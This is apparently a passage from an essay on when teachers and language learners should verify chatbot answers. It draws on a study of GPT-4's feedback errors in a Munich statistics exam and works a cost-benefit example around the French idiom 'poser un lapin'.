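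Official bodies are investing in training. The OECD and the European Commission have written an AI literacy framework, which will inform part of the 2029 round of PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, according to the OECD's *Event Agenda*. Libraries are training teachers too. University of Minnesota Libraries' *New workshop improves AI literacy for K-12 educators* (2026) describes a full-day session in June 2026 that paid schoolteachers for their time, because many lack the time and money for such courses. The organiser, Lindsay Matts-Benson, regards AI as a literacy problem rather than a technology problem.

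For reference questions, training would probably do more good if it taught pupils a specific check, such as opening the link and finding the sentence that contains the chatbot's figure. Unlike general advice to be critical, this tells pupils what to do and lets them distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones.

### Have experts check in advance

Teachers can also do part of the checking before learners ask anything, by writing the prompts, choosing the sources a chatbot may use, or supplying the correct answers. Writing a good prompt takes the least effort of these. An instructor's prompt that named the subject and the style helped GPT-4o find nearly all the unsuitable terms in students' sentences, and any student can reuse such a prompt.

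Chatbots make a surprising number of errors even when they are given the correct answers. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* describes a mock exam in introductory statistics at the University of Munich in January 2024. Seventy students worked through up to 38 tasks, and GPT-4 commented on their answers. With each answer, it received the task, the instructors' solution and the marking guidelines.

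Of the 2,389 comments, 167 (7%) contained an error, and errors appeared in 25 of the 38 tasks. The researchers defined errors broadly, as anything that might confuse or mislead a student in a first statistics course. Each student received about 34 comments, so on average two or three were faulty.

Most of the errors were in comments on wrong answers. About 11% of these comments contained an error, compared with 2.6% of comments on right answers. Students who got the task wrong needed the explanation but were less able to judge it than those who got it right, who could often see that a faulty comment made no sense.

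Two tasks produced 64 of the 167 faulty comments. In one, students had to read values from a new table, but GPT-4 kept referring to an earlier one. In the other, a variable recorded only whether a household had children, and GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. An instructor who tested each task with a few sample answers would probably have caught both problems. Fixing them would have reduced the error rate from 7% to about 4.3%.

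The instructors' solutions caused some of the trouble. One gave the answer to a question about holiday spending as "30 cents". Ten students wrote 0.3021 euros, which was correct, and GPT-4 told them it was wrong. In 14 comments on another task, GPT-4 showed the formula from the solution but explained a different method, which students also learned in the course. A student could follow the explanation and still not understand the formula.

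Checking a sample of comments is less useful for catching errors that appear in only some of them. GPT-4 gave different explanations to students who had chosen the same options, and only some of the explanations defined the underlying concept. A teacher who has approved one student's comment therefore still knows little about the quality of the next.

A teacher could read every comment first, as human tutors did with LearnLM's messages in the UK trial. Reading the Munich comments at 30 seconds each would have taken about 20 hours, or 95 hours if all of the roughly 300 students in the course had completed the exam. In such a course, the realistic alternative to chatbot feedback is usually no individual feedback, and 93% of the students who answered a survey question about GPT-4's feedback found it useful. The survey measured their satisfaction, so it doesn't show whether they noticed the errors.

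The model used in Munich was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models would probably confuse the two tables less often. Instructors would still need to define variables clearly and list every acceptable form of an answer.

The OECD wants education systems to go further and develop tools with teachers, because general-purpose chatbots rarely follow a curriculum. Teachers could then see what students ask and control how the tool responds. The OECD even suggests that they could set a tool's level of "hallucinations", though they would presumably want none. Limiting a chatbot to approved sources keeps out bad web pages, but the model can still misread a good source, as GPT-4 did with the table.

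The main objection to this policy is that experts can prepare only for questions they expect. They can expect the questions that come up in exams, set texts and vocabulary lists. But a learner halfway through a novel may ask about any phrase on the page, and no teacher has written a prompt or an answer key for it. The policy therefore works better for coursework than for looking things up.

### One idiom, three users

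Suppose three people ask a chatbot about *poser un lapin*. A beginner has come across it in a novel and wants to know what it means. An advanced learner wants to use it in an email to a French client who missed a meeting. A teacher is preparing a worksheet for 30 pupils that will include a definition, two examples and a note on where the phrase comes from.

Whether teachers and learners should check an answer depends on the chance that it is wrong (*p*), the chance that the check would reveal the mistake (*q*), the time the check takes (*c*) and the harm the mistake would do. Checking is worthwhile when the harm would be greater than *c*/(*pq*). The table uses invented figures and measures harm in minutes of the person's time.

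| User | Chance of an error | Chance that the check finds it | Time to check | Worth checking if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2% | 80% | 5 minutes | 313 minutes |
| Advanced learner | 5% | 90% | 2 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Teacher | 5% | 90% | 10 minutes | 222 minutes, or 7 per pupil |

The beginner gets wrong answers less often because current models can easily explain a common idiom, while questions about style and word histories are harder. The beginner also takes longer to find and understand a dictionary entry.

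By this estimate, the beginner should usually accept the answer and keep reading, because misunderstanding one line of a novel doesn't waste five hours. A quicker precaution is to give the chatbot the whole sentence and then see whether the meaning fits the next page. If the narrator is still waiting in the café, "he played a trick on me" looks doubtful, and the beginner should check a bilingual dictionary. Looking it up also makes sense if the beginner plans to write an essay about the scene.

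A beginner who wants to complain to a friend in French can instead write *tu n'es pas venu* ("you didn't come"), which uses words they already know and needs no checking.

The advanced learner probably knows what the idiom means, or can work it out from examples, so the risk is its register. French dictionaries label *poser un lapin* as informal, and a client might find it flippant or accusing. If the learner doesn't say who will read the email, a chatbot may correct the grammar and leave the phrase alone. Looking the phrase up in a dictionary that labels informal usage would take two minutes and settle the question, and a corpus would show who says it to whom. Offending a client could easily be worse than losing 44 minutes, so the learner should check. The same sentence in a text to a close friend would need no check.

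The teacher can judge the definition and examples by reading them, but can't judge the note on the phrase's origin this way, because knowing French well doesn't make someone an expert on the history of French slang. A chatbot can easily make up a charming story about rabbits. Historical dictionaries trace the phrase to nineteenth-century slang for leaving a prostitute unpaid, and a teacher of 12-year-olds would want to know that before inviting questions. The teacher should look up the origin in such a dictionary or leave it out.

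A mistake on the worksheet would also reach 30 pupils, who have good reason to trust their teacher and little reason to check. The teacher's ten minutes are worthwhile even if the mistake would waste only about seven minutes of each pupil's time.

Under Tiulkanov's chart, the teacher could ask about the idiom but the beginner could not, even though the beginner has the least to lose from a wrong answer. If the beginner's French text were a medicine leaflet, however, even a very small chance of error would justify asking a pharmacist instead.
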